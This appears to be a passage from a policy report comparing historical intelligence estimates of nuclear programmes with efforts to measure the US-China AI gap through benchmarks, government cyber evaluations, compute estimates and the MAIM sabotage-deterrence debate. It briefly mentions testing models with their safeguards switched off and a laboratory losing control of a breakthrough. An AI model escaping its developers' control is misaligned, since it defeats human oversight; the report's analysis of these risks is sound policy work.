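The United States underestimated the programme that followed. Its planners began the 1991 Gulf War with two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list, but United Nations (UN) inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). The United States bombed the sites it knew about, but many bombs missed. The inspectors removed much of what survived the bombing. In January 1993, American cruise missiles hit an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspections. Fuhrmann judges that the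 strike greatly reduced Iraq's remaining capacity to use one enrichment method.

American analysts had once missed a large secret nuclear programme, and in October 2002 an intelligence estimate held that Iraq had restarted its nuclear work and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade unless stopped. The evidence included Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which CIA analysts believed were for enrichment. Energy Department experts thought the tubes were for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau also dissented, but Iraq's history of concealment persuaded many others. In March 2003 the head of the international inspectors reported no evidence of a revived programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later.

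The American team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that it had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Coe and Vaynman noted that American officials had misread Iraq's secrecy. This false alarm had the worst result of all the cases here, because it helped to start a war that overthrew a government and was followed by a long and violent occupation.

### Syria and Iran

Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor at al Kibar in Syria in September 2007. American intelligence was confident that the building held a reactor, but it had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush had already turned down an Israeli request to bomb the reactor. He wrote in his memoirs that the air force could have destroyed it easily, but that attacking a country without warning would have caused "severe blowback". Israel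 attacked alone, few leaders condemned the strike, and Syria bulldozed the remains.

Fuhrmann expected Iran to be a harder target, because an attacker would need to hit several plants instead of one. The public estimates also disagreed about Iran's intentions. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. The facilities looked more worrying, because by June Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body. That is a short technical step from weapons grade. Israel's government said it could not wait any longer.

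Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, including the underground plant at Fordow. American officials disagreed about how far the strikes had set back the programme. An early military intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon soon claimed up to two years. The strikes destroyed equipment, but they also led Iran to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspections had been one of the best sources of information about the programme. Inspectors could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. The strikes did not settle the conflict, and Iran and the United States were at war in 2026. It is too early to say how close Iran was to deciding to build a bomb, or whether the attacks made that decision more likely.

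### Which way the estimates went wrong

States have missed real threats, such as the Soviet bomb and Iraq's programme before 1991, and raised false alarms, such as the missile gap and Iraq in 2002. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that political scientist Alexander Montgomery sees the 2002 mistake as part of a decades-old pattern of exaggerating nuclear threats. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, described how the United States had overestimated some programmes and underestimated others. Montgomery and Adam Mount developed the same question in *Misestimation* (2014). Good Authority describes archival research on American, British and German intelligence, and notes that there have been both panics and surprises since the Second World War.

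Forecasting from what a country could build can lead to both kinds of error. An analyst may predict weapons that the country's leaders never order, as with the 500 Soviet missiles, or underestimate what the country can build, as with Soviet uranium, and predict a date that is too late.

Analysts judged facilities better than intentions in some cases and worse in others. In Syria and Iran, inspectors or satellites found the facilities, and the argument was about their purpose. Purpose is hard to judge because the technology for nuclear energy and nuclear weapons looks the same, as Fuhrmann (2015) points out in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*. In the Soviet and Chinese cases, analysts were wrong about the factories but mostly right about how the rival would behave once it had a bomb. Predicting whether a government will build a weapon seems to be harder than predicting whether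 it will use one recklessly, perhaps because reckless use is rare. Judgements may also improve with practice. Nicholas Miller found in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2022) that American judgements of which countries wanted the bomb were poor early in the Cold War and became much better.

### When governments attack

Governments have attacked nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941, but Fuhrmann counts only a handful of cases outside an ongoing war. In peacetime, governments have more often considered an attack and decided against it. The table gives examples from his survey.

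| Period | Who considered attacking | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Some American officials | Soviet Union | The government rejected preventive war |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel's Dimona reactor | Egypt had plans but did not use them |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Border fighting ended without a strike |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa's Y Plant | Washington declined to help |
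| 1981 | Libya | Dimona | Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan's Kahuta plant | India called off one raid at the last minute |
| 1984 | Pakistan | Indian nuclear sites | No attack followed |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | The two countries reached a temporary deal |

The list is certainly incomplete, because governments keep such plans secret. It also mixes detailed plans with proposals that may never have had much support. Bundy later dismissed the American discussions about China as just talk, until Burr and Richelson's documents showed that he had played a leading part in them.

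Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, assembled every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found this was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state with the programme had a highly autocratic government, and when the two states' foreign policies were opposed. In one of their statistical models, the coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. If there were no real link, an estimate that strong would appear in only about one in 200 samples. Other researchers later obtained the same coefficient from the original data and code, which confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether the cases belong in the data.

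Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. This is hard to reconcile with the individual cases. The likely consequences of a war helped stop the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and fear of condemnation was one reason India spared Kahuta. The difference may arise because the data combine real attacks with attacks that governments only considered, which makes them better at showing why governments consider an attack than why leaders order one. A serious threat may lead a government to draw up plans, and the likely consequences may then determine whether it carries them out.

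*Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, examines whether attacks slow a nuclear programme down. Results have varied widely. In 1943, Allied bombing of a plant in Norway that served Germany's nuclear programme set production back by only a few months. The Israeli raid on Syria apparently ended the project. In 1991 the United States dropped far more bombs on Iraq and still missed much of its programme. The best predictor of success in these cases is whether the programme depended on a single facility that the attacker could find. A strike therefore works best early on, when the attacker is least sure that the programme is meant for weapons.

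### How far the comparison with AI holds

A nuclear programme needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either requires special plants that are hard to hide. Advanced AI needs compute, and the largest data centres are at least as easy to see. But the same chips can train a new model one month and serve customers the next, with little outward change. Analysts looking at Lanzhou had to work out what one building was for, whereas analysts looking at a data centre would have to keep checking, because its use can change.

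American analysts thought that export controls were limiting the Soviet Union's uranium supply, and they treated evidence to the contrary as a mistake. The Soviets used poorer ore, much as Chinese developers have tried to do more with fewer or weaker chips. The surprise over DeepSeek's models in 2025 came partly from a similar assumption that controls were working. Controls can still be useful, since the Soviet Union might have built its bomb sooner with better ore. But a government that restricts a rival's supplies should be especially careful when it uses those restrictions to estimate the rival's progress.

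Nuclear tests settled whether a rival had a bomb in a way that nothing in AI does. The United States was routinely operating a basic detection network by the spring of 1949. Burr recounts that on 9 September, less than two weeks after the Soviet explosion, the head of the CIA told Truman about unusual radioactivity. In 1964, American scientists identified the fuel in China's bomb within days. AI improves gradually, so there may be no moment when a rival crosses a threshold as clear as getting a bomb.

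Gradual progress helps analysts, however. The CIA had no Soviet bomb to examine in 1947, only uranium surveys and calcium shipments. Analysts today can test the AI models a rival releases every few months and compare the results with their earlier forecasts. They can therefore find their mistakes much sooner, at least about the work the rival chooses to release.

A trained AI model is also easier to copy than a bomb. Spies helped the Soviets design their bomb, but the Soviets still had to make the plutonium, and it took them four years after Hiroshima. Someone who steals a trained model can use it as soon as they have enough chips to run it. An attack on a data centre may therefore achieve less than an attack on an enrichment plant. Robert Johnson estimated that bombing China's facilities would delay its nuclear programme by four or five years. If a laboratory has stored a copy of its model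 elsewhere, an attack might delay its use of the model only until it finds other computers, although the laboratory would also lose capacity to train the next one.

The nuclear programmes in these cases belonged to governments, even when foreign companies supplied parts, so analysts had to understand a single leadership, whose leader could order the programme to stop. Private companies build most frontier AI. They publish research, advertise their products and compete for staff, so they reveal far more than the Soviet programme did. In 1948, CIA officers reported that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. But a foreign analyst also has to judge what each company wants, what its government knows about it and whether that government could stop it, because an offer of restraint from Washington or Beijing is worth less if the companies can ignore it.

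The most important difference may be the likely target. Most of the attacks in the record were on states without nuclear weapons. The main exception came during a war, when Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in Israel in 1991 and missed. Some American officials wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders seriously considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, but neither attack happened. China and the United States can each retaliate with nuclear weapons, and each has many data centres, so they are much more like the Soviet Union and China in those two cases than like Iraq or Syria.

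The conditions Fuhrmann and Kreps identified are less reassuring. The United States and China fought in Korea, their foreign policies often conflict, and China is an autocracy. On this evidence, American officials would be likely to discuss an attack on Chinese AI if they thought it was close to a dangerous advance. The nuclear record gives them good reasons to reject the idea, but it contains only a few rivalries between nuclear powers, and those governments already knew roughly what the weapon they feared could do.

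## Measuring the gap with models that can be tested

Outsiders can test China's open-weight models, but estimates published in 2026 put the American lead at anywhere from almost nothing to eight months, and one forecast went up to nine.

### How analysts calculate a lead in months

Testers give models from both countries the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics or programming, and combine each model's results into one score. They then count the months since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best.

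The research organisation Epoch AI combines benchmark results into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 when it came out on 18 November 2025. The United States therefore passed K2.6's level in November, five months before K2.6 came out.

The same index can produce different estimates under other reasonable rules. K2.6 is slightly closer to GPT-5 than to Gemini 3 Pro, so an analyst who matched it with GPT-5 would report a lag of more than eight months. Another analyst might convert the gap in points into time. The best American model on that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, 6.1 points above K2.6. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap represents about five months of progress.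 The lag also grows every day until the follower releases a better model, and without one from China it would have passed six months by the end of May.

Epoch's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on what it counts as catching up, because benchmark scores are uncertain. When it compared the two from January to May 2026, it treated an open model as level unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin, and found an average lag of four months. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score.

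Epoch AI also revises old scores as it collects more results. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, was 2.2 points below OpenAI's o3 in one edition of the index and 0.8 points below in a later one. When Epoch compares the two countries, it treats models within one point of each other as equal, so the revision alone would mean that China had caught up with o3 by December 2025.

### What the main measurements found

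The largest recent figure is a forecast from November 2026. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, among other reasons. Ahmed cites smaller estimates of the current gap, with Mozilla putting it at three to six months and Epoch at six to seven. On Artificial Analysis's index, the American score was 65 and the Chinese score was 47.

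A month earlier, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, but even if its figure is correct, China could still be months behind. K2.6 was five months behind when it scored only 4 per cent below GPT-5.4 Pro. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting 100 from every Epoch score would turn that 4 per cent gap into 11 per cent without any change in the models. On Epoch's present scale, a 3 per cent gap would correspond to about four months.

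Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, produced the sharpest disagreement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, two government bodies that test AI models, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a less favourable result.

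The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 also scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts the leading American models' average at 76 per cent. UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months.

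UK AISI had already measured the lag in hacking for earlier models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the simulated network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute had found gaps of six to ten months for models from January to September 2025. It warned that the newer figures do not show whether open models will match the large improvements that American models made in April 2026.

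CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), also from July, found a similar gap in hacking and a slightly larger one overall. GLM-5.2 came out in June and had about the same general ability as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

In May, CAISI (2026) had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method that psychologists developed for human exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the problem is:

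1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI chose the ability and difficulty values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted them to a scale on which each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a problem that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

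The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, but noted that Artificial Analysis's index shows a fairly steady one. CAISI itself says only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. Its figure for GLM-5.2 two months later was smaller, which also gives little support to the idea of a steadily widening gap, although CAISI had changed some of its tests by then.

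The broadest measurements differ on whether China has ever been ahead. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed" and the lead has changed hands several times since early 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. By March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7 per cent. On Epoch's index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a gap that ranged from 4 months to 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Even DeepSeek's R1, which Stanford says briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, was about three points below OpenAI's o1 on Epoch's index.

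The leading Chinese developer keeps changing too. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be China's best model in November 2025 and saw growing depth among Chinese developers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced it in April 2026, and Z.ai and Moonshot released stronger models by July. An analyst who followed only DeepSeek would have missed most of this progress.

### Why the answers differ

The table gives CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two American models. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months before DeepSeek's model, and GPT-5.5 came out at almost the same time.

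| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of three tests) | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Science (average of two tests) | 82% | 82% | 88% |
| Software, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software, private test (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Abstract reasoning, private test (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

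DeepSeek was far behind both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on the last three tests in the table, but an analyst who looked only at mathematics and science would conclude that it was less than three months behind. The mathematics tests are also too easy to separate the best models, because a model that scores 96 per cent has almost no room to improve.

The size of the gap also depends on how the scores are averaged. If each of the nine tests counts equally, DeepSeek's model is 14 percentage points behind GPT-5.5. CAISI's policy is to weight five fields equally, so its single test of abstract reasoning counts as much as three mathematics tests together. With that weighting, a simple average of the same scores gives a gap of 20 points.

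Small differences in scores can also become large differences in months. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by about seven percentage points in hacking, and the two were within about two points of each other on every other test that CAISI gave both models. CAISI matched DeepSeek's model with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which were released four months apart. A government should therefore be cautious about treating a two-month change in the gap as a trend.

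Developers usually report better results than outside testers do. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 61. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and beat the older Opus 4.8 on 30, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). These counts don't show how large the wins were, and Moonshot chose the tests.

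Choosing favourable tests may explain part of the difference. Developers can also tune a model to well-known public benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its general ability. Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. It therefore thinks its estimate may be too low. Private tests avoid much of this problem, but outsiders cannot check the questions.

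Testers must also decide how much help and effort to allow. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. UK AISI set the same limit on how much text each model could process, but did not try to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

An equal limit on spending would have favoured the Chinese models. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 on hacking tasks that both always solved, so one attempt with Opus 4.5 cost as much as about 45 with DeepSeek's model. Extra attempts help most when a model succeeds occasionally. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten runs, while the two most capable American models succeeded in six and seven.

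Comparing open and closed models is close to comparing China and the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The two comparisons could give different results if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, and unreleased models may already distort both.

American and British testers also had access that a Chinese analyst would lack. In the hacking tests, CAISI and UK AISI used versions of the American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off. The public versions block many of the same requests, so if Beijing relied on them, it could underestimate what American models can do in a cyberattack. Washington, by contrast, can download most of China's best models and run them without restrictions.

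Most of the organisations measuring the gap have an interest in the result. Chinese developers want customers, and UK AISI's advice to strengthen cyber defences sounds more urgent if the gap is short. CAISI evaluates Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to, and its official role includes advancing American leadership in AI. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda.

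CAISI chose its tests before it saw DeepSeek's results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that its equipment was working. These precautions make it harder to bias a result deliberately, but CAISI still decides which abilities to test and how much each one counts.

### What distillation would mean for the gap

Suppose the leading country's test scores rise by 14 points a year and two followers are each six months, or 7 points, behind. One follower does its own research and improves at the same rate, while the other can only copy what the leader releases. As long as the leader keeps releasing better models, tests show the same gap for both. If the leader then makes no progress for a year, the independent follower catches up after six months and finishes the year 7 points ahead, while the copier catches up and stops. A government that knows only the size of the gap therefore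 cannot tell whether its rival could overtake it.

American officials believe that Chinese developers copy a good deal from American models. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said on 8 September 2026 that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through malicious and targeted distillation, The Korea Times reported. Chinese laboratories deny this, according to Ahmed. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had already accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to train K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. If so, some of K3's progress may have come from extra compute instead of copying.

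K3's uneven results fit the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained a model on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. The Decoder suggests this could explain why K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking. However, Moonshot may have put less work into K3's hacking ability, and K3 was compared with American models whose outer safeguards were off.

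Other evidence fits this explanation less well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, the opposite of what the explanation predicts, so weak hacking is not common to all Chinese models. Fable 5 came out only in June, a few weeks before K3's launch. Moonshot might have had time to use it for some final training, but probably not to build the whole model. K3 also beat Fable 5 in some tests, which would be hard to achieve by copying alone.

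The security company Irregular also found K3 stronger at hacking than one might expect from the government tests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long hacking tasks that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and K3 had solved some by the summer. Irregular concludes that the gap to the frontier may be shrinking on some tasks of this kind.

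If American companies stop distillation and Chinese progress then slows, that would suggest distillation had mattered. But tighter chip controls could slow progress at the same time, so even a nine-month gap would not prove that distillation had kept Chinese models close. If Washington assumed it had, it might dismiss a rival that was short of chips but could overtake the United States once it had enough.

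## Estimating hidden models, resources and intentions

Outsiders cannot test a model they have no access to. In spring 2026, Anthropic made its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, available only to selected organisations. METR, an American organisation that measures AI abilities, evaluated an early version in March. It estimated that the length of task Mythos could complete about half the time was at least 16 hours, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours. METR could give only a lower limit for Mythos because its test tasks were too short to show where the model would start to fail. It added the result to its public chart on 8 May, so a Chinese analyst who relied on the chart would have learned of it about two months after the evaluation.

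JPMorganChase, which was testing Mythos, warned in a report on US–China competition that the model's skill at finding software flaws could widen the gap between countries overnight. A foreign government without access would have to infer what such a model can do from the resources used to build it, its developers' behaviour and the accounts of people who had seen it.

### Estimating compute from chips and power

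Compute is the usual starting point, because the largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips. An analyst can estimate the size of a run with a simple formula:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a site draws 70 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The site then holds about 50,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that speed, a 90-day run would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

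This estimate could easily be wrong. If half the chips are serving customers, the training run is half as large as estimated. If the chips are also a weaker design that does half as much work per watt, it is a quarter as large. But if the analyst has missed a second site of the same size, the run could be twice as large as estimated, which is eight times the lowest figure. The developer may also have found a training method that needs a third as much compute for the same result. The strongest model that fits the evidence would then have had the equivalent of 24 times as much compute as the weakest.

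Satellite images can show a data centre's size, its cooling equipment and how fast it is growing. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the sites used for frontier models are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily. But images cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers.

Sales and customs records help analysts count chips, but they leave out smuggled ones, and seizures show only the smuggled shipments that were caught. If Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips, as Kratsios alleged, an estimate of its chips based on legal sales would be too low. A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country, where analysts may attribute them to someone else. Chip counts can also overstate the computing power in use, because some chips sit idle in data centres that lack customers or skilled staff.

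### What money, people and documents reveal

Spending shows how seriously a country takes AI, but much of the money may not go toward new models. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Some of that pays for computers that serve existing customers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan for AI, but that money could go to robots and factory software as easily as to a frontier model. Announcements may also exaggerate what a company or bank will spend.

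Hiring can reveal a project before it produces anything. If a laboratory starts recruiting engineers who know how to connect 100,000 chips, it probably expects to have that many. But companies also advertise jobs they never fill, and a few exceptional researchers may matter more than hundreds of new staff.

Research papers describe methods that satellites cannot detect, and a sudden stop in publishing can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission, and he correctly suspected a secret bomb project. Such a stop is weaker evidence in AI because companies also withhold research to keep ideas from competitors.

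Procurement notices, which invite companies to bid for public contracts, show what an army or ministry wants to buy. A notice for software that picks out ships in satellite images is good evidence of military interest in AI, but it does not show that anyone delivered the software or that it worked. Private laboratories need not publish such notices, and governments can keep sensitive contracts secret.

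Spies and intercepted messages can reveal what other indicators cannot, such as how well a hidden model performs in the laboratory's own tests. But a source may boast or repeat rumours, and a laboratory's managers may themselves believe flattering results. A government can also spread false information. China has reportedly advised its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which limits their contact with foreigners. The advice could be a sign of a secret programme, but Beijing may only want to protect trade secrets or keep them from being arrested.

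Several indicators can agree and still be wrong for the same reason. Chip purchases, power use and spending all mainly measure compute, so all three could make a rival look far behind if it has found a more efficient way to train.

### Who makes the estimates

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) devoted about a page of its annual threat assessment, published in March, to AI. The agencies ranked China as the most capable competitor and wrote that it was promoting AI use on a large scale, helped by its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. They did not estimate the gap in months or mention AGI in that part of the report.

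The agencies did not say how sure they were that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. In their 2025 assessment, they said China "almost certainly" had a strategy for doing so, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. The change may only be editorial. The agencies tell policymakers more in classified briefings, so a short public text does not show that they know little.

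The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI and White House offices to gather and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. CAISI contributes technical skill, but its published evaluations of Chinese models cover only those it can obtain. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, including AGI, whose tasks include studying adversaries' progress.

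In August 2026, CNAS was still urging the US government to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the most important advances in performance. Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, has also said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI programme. Settling that question early would make it harder for officials to lower the standard of evidence in a crisis.

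American officials may know about unreleased American models while seeing only China's released ones. If they compare the two, they will overestimate the American lead. Outsiders cannot make this mistake because they don't know about the unreleased models.

Little is publicly known about how Beijing judges American laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Americans should assume Chinese analysts understand the strategic importance of AI as well as American ones do. That assumption is a sensible precaution, but it is not evidence of what those analysts think.

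A commentary on China-US Focus, a website based in Hong Kong, infers American aims from government documents. It treats a general AI order from President Trump's first term as part of a strategy for leadership in AGI. It also describes the Stargate data-centre project as the cornerstone of a January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, but Stargate is a private venture that OpenAI and its partners announced a week after President Biden signed that order. Although unofficial, the commentary shows how a foreign reader can mistake a company's plan for a government's.

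At a Washington event, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why Xi Jinping would tolerate even a small American lead in AI if he believed what American laboratories said about the technology (Rinehart 2025, *China's AI Strategy*). Xi may not believe the laboratories, he may expect Chinese companies to catch up quickly, or he may be more worried than he appears. Each explanation implies a different Chinese response to an American breakthrough, and there is too little public evidence to choose between them.

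### Was DeepSeek's R1 an intelligence failure?

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. A week later, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent in a day as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had thought.

DeepSeek had already published most of the important evidence. It showed a preview of R1 in November 2024, and on 26 December it released V3, the model it built R1 from, with a technical report. In the report, DeepSeek said that V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

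At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, DeepSeek's cluster would draw only about 3 megawatts, so an analyst looking for enormous data centres would probably have overlooked it. But the analyst could have learned from DeepSeek's papers, a month before R1 was released, that the company could build a strong model with modest resources.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold cites The Cipher Brief's report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, along with many leading AI developers, professed surprise at DeepSeek's achievement. The Cipher Brief took this to mean that the intelligence agencies had not done enough research to warn of it. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because the agencies may have issued classified warnings that officials ignored or never read.

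The failure was probably that too few people took a small Chinese company's published results seriously, perhaps because they expected export controls to hold it back. Anyone could learn about V3 without spying, so a lack of secret intelligence was not the main problem. Investors and rival developers also missed V3's importance, although they had strong reasons to follow the field.

Many commentators then overreacted by treating $5.576 million as the full cost of competing with OpenAI, although DeepSeek had stated in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. An official who ignored V3 in December and believed these commentators in late January would have underestimated DeepSeek and then overestimated it about a month later.

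### Four obstacles to watching a rival

Arnold was responding to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any such attempt. He argued that MAIM depends on each state knowing what its rival is doing, and identified four obstacles.

The usual indicators are poor measures of progress. Arnold accepts that governments should track compute, chips and data centres, but says that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much. His main example is R1. He would also track talent and energy, though he doubts that even a complete list of indicators would be enough.

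A laboratory could also make a sudden breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a rival understood what had happened. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, worries about almost the opposite situation, a long and ambiguous period before AGI in which governments have time to misjudge each other. Both could happen. Years of unclear signals might make officials so used to false alarms that they miss a sudden advance.

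AI development is spread across many laboratories and sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models and several in Europe. He thinks China can judge its rivals' progress more easily than they can judge China's, because Western laboratories have weak security and open societies are easier to spy on. Chinese open-weight models offset some of this advantage.

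Watching a rival can provoke it. A spy who finds out how advanced a model is may also steal the method for building it, and the rival cannot easily tell which the spy was sent to do. Both governments will respond with more secrecy, which makes their estimates of each other less accurate.

Arnold uses two invented cases to show the consequences. In the first, a false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, but the chips are for a national cloud-computing service. Washington sabotages the project and China retaliates. In the second, a missed warning, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first and becomes too strong to challenge. The second case assumes that a lead in AI would bring that much power, which Fearon and others doubt.

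Hendrycks, who helped write the MAIM proposal, and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they argue that these problems come from developing superintelligence, not from MAIM. They expect states to spy on each other and consider sabotage with or without a doctrine, and say MAIM would add clearer warnings, talks and agreed ways to verify what each side is doing. They also cite projections that AI systems doing all their own research would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond.

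They are right that a government without a deterrence policy would face the same uncertainty, but a policy of sabotage makes a false alarm more harmful. The mistake made by the analysts in Arnold's first case would waste money if the government they advised planned only to strengthen its own defences, but it could start a conflict if that government had promised to sabotage dangerous projects. The forecast of months or years is also uncertain, and it helps only if the rival notices when the process begins.

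Hendrycks and Khoja point out that powerful states can easily penetrate most AI laboratories, which makes spying and sabotage possible. The US government wants American companies to prevent theft, but better security would also make it harder for China to see that a laboratory was not close to a breakthrough.

### Is China trying to build AGI?

A government also has to estimate what its rival wants, and Chinese leaders, ministries and companies may want different things. Stokes judged that AGI was a rising priority for Beijing but not its guiding aim. He based this judgement on four interpretations of Chinese policy and concluded that China's approach was a mixture of all four.

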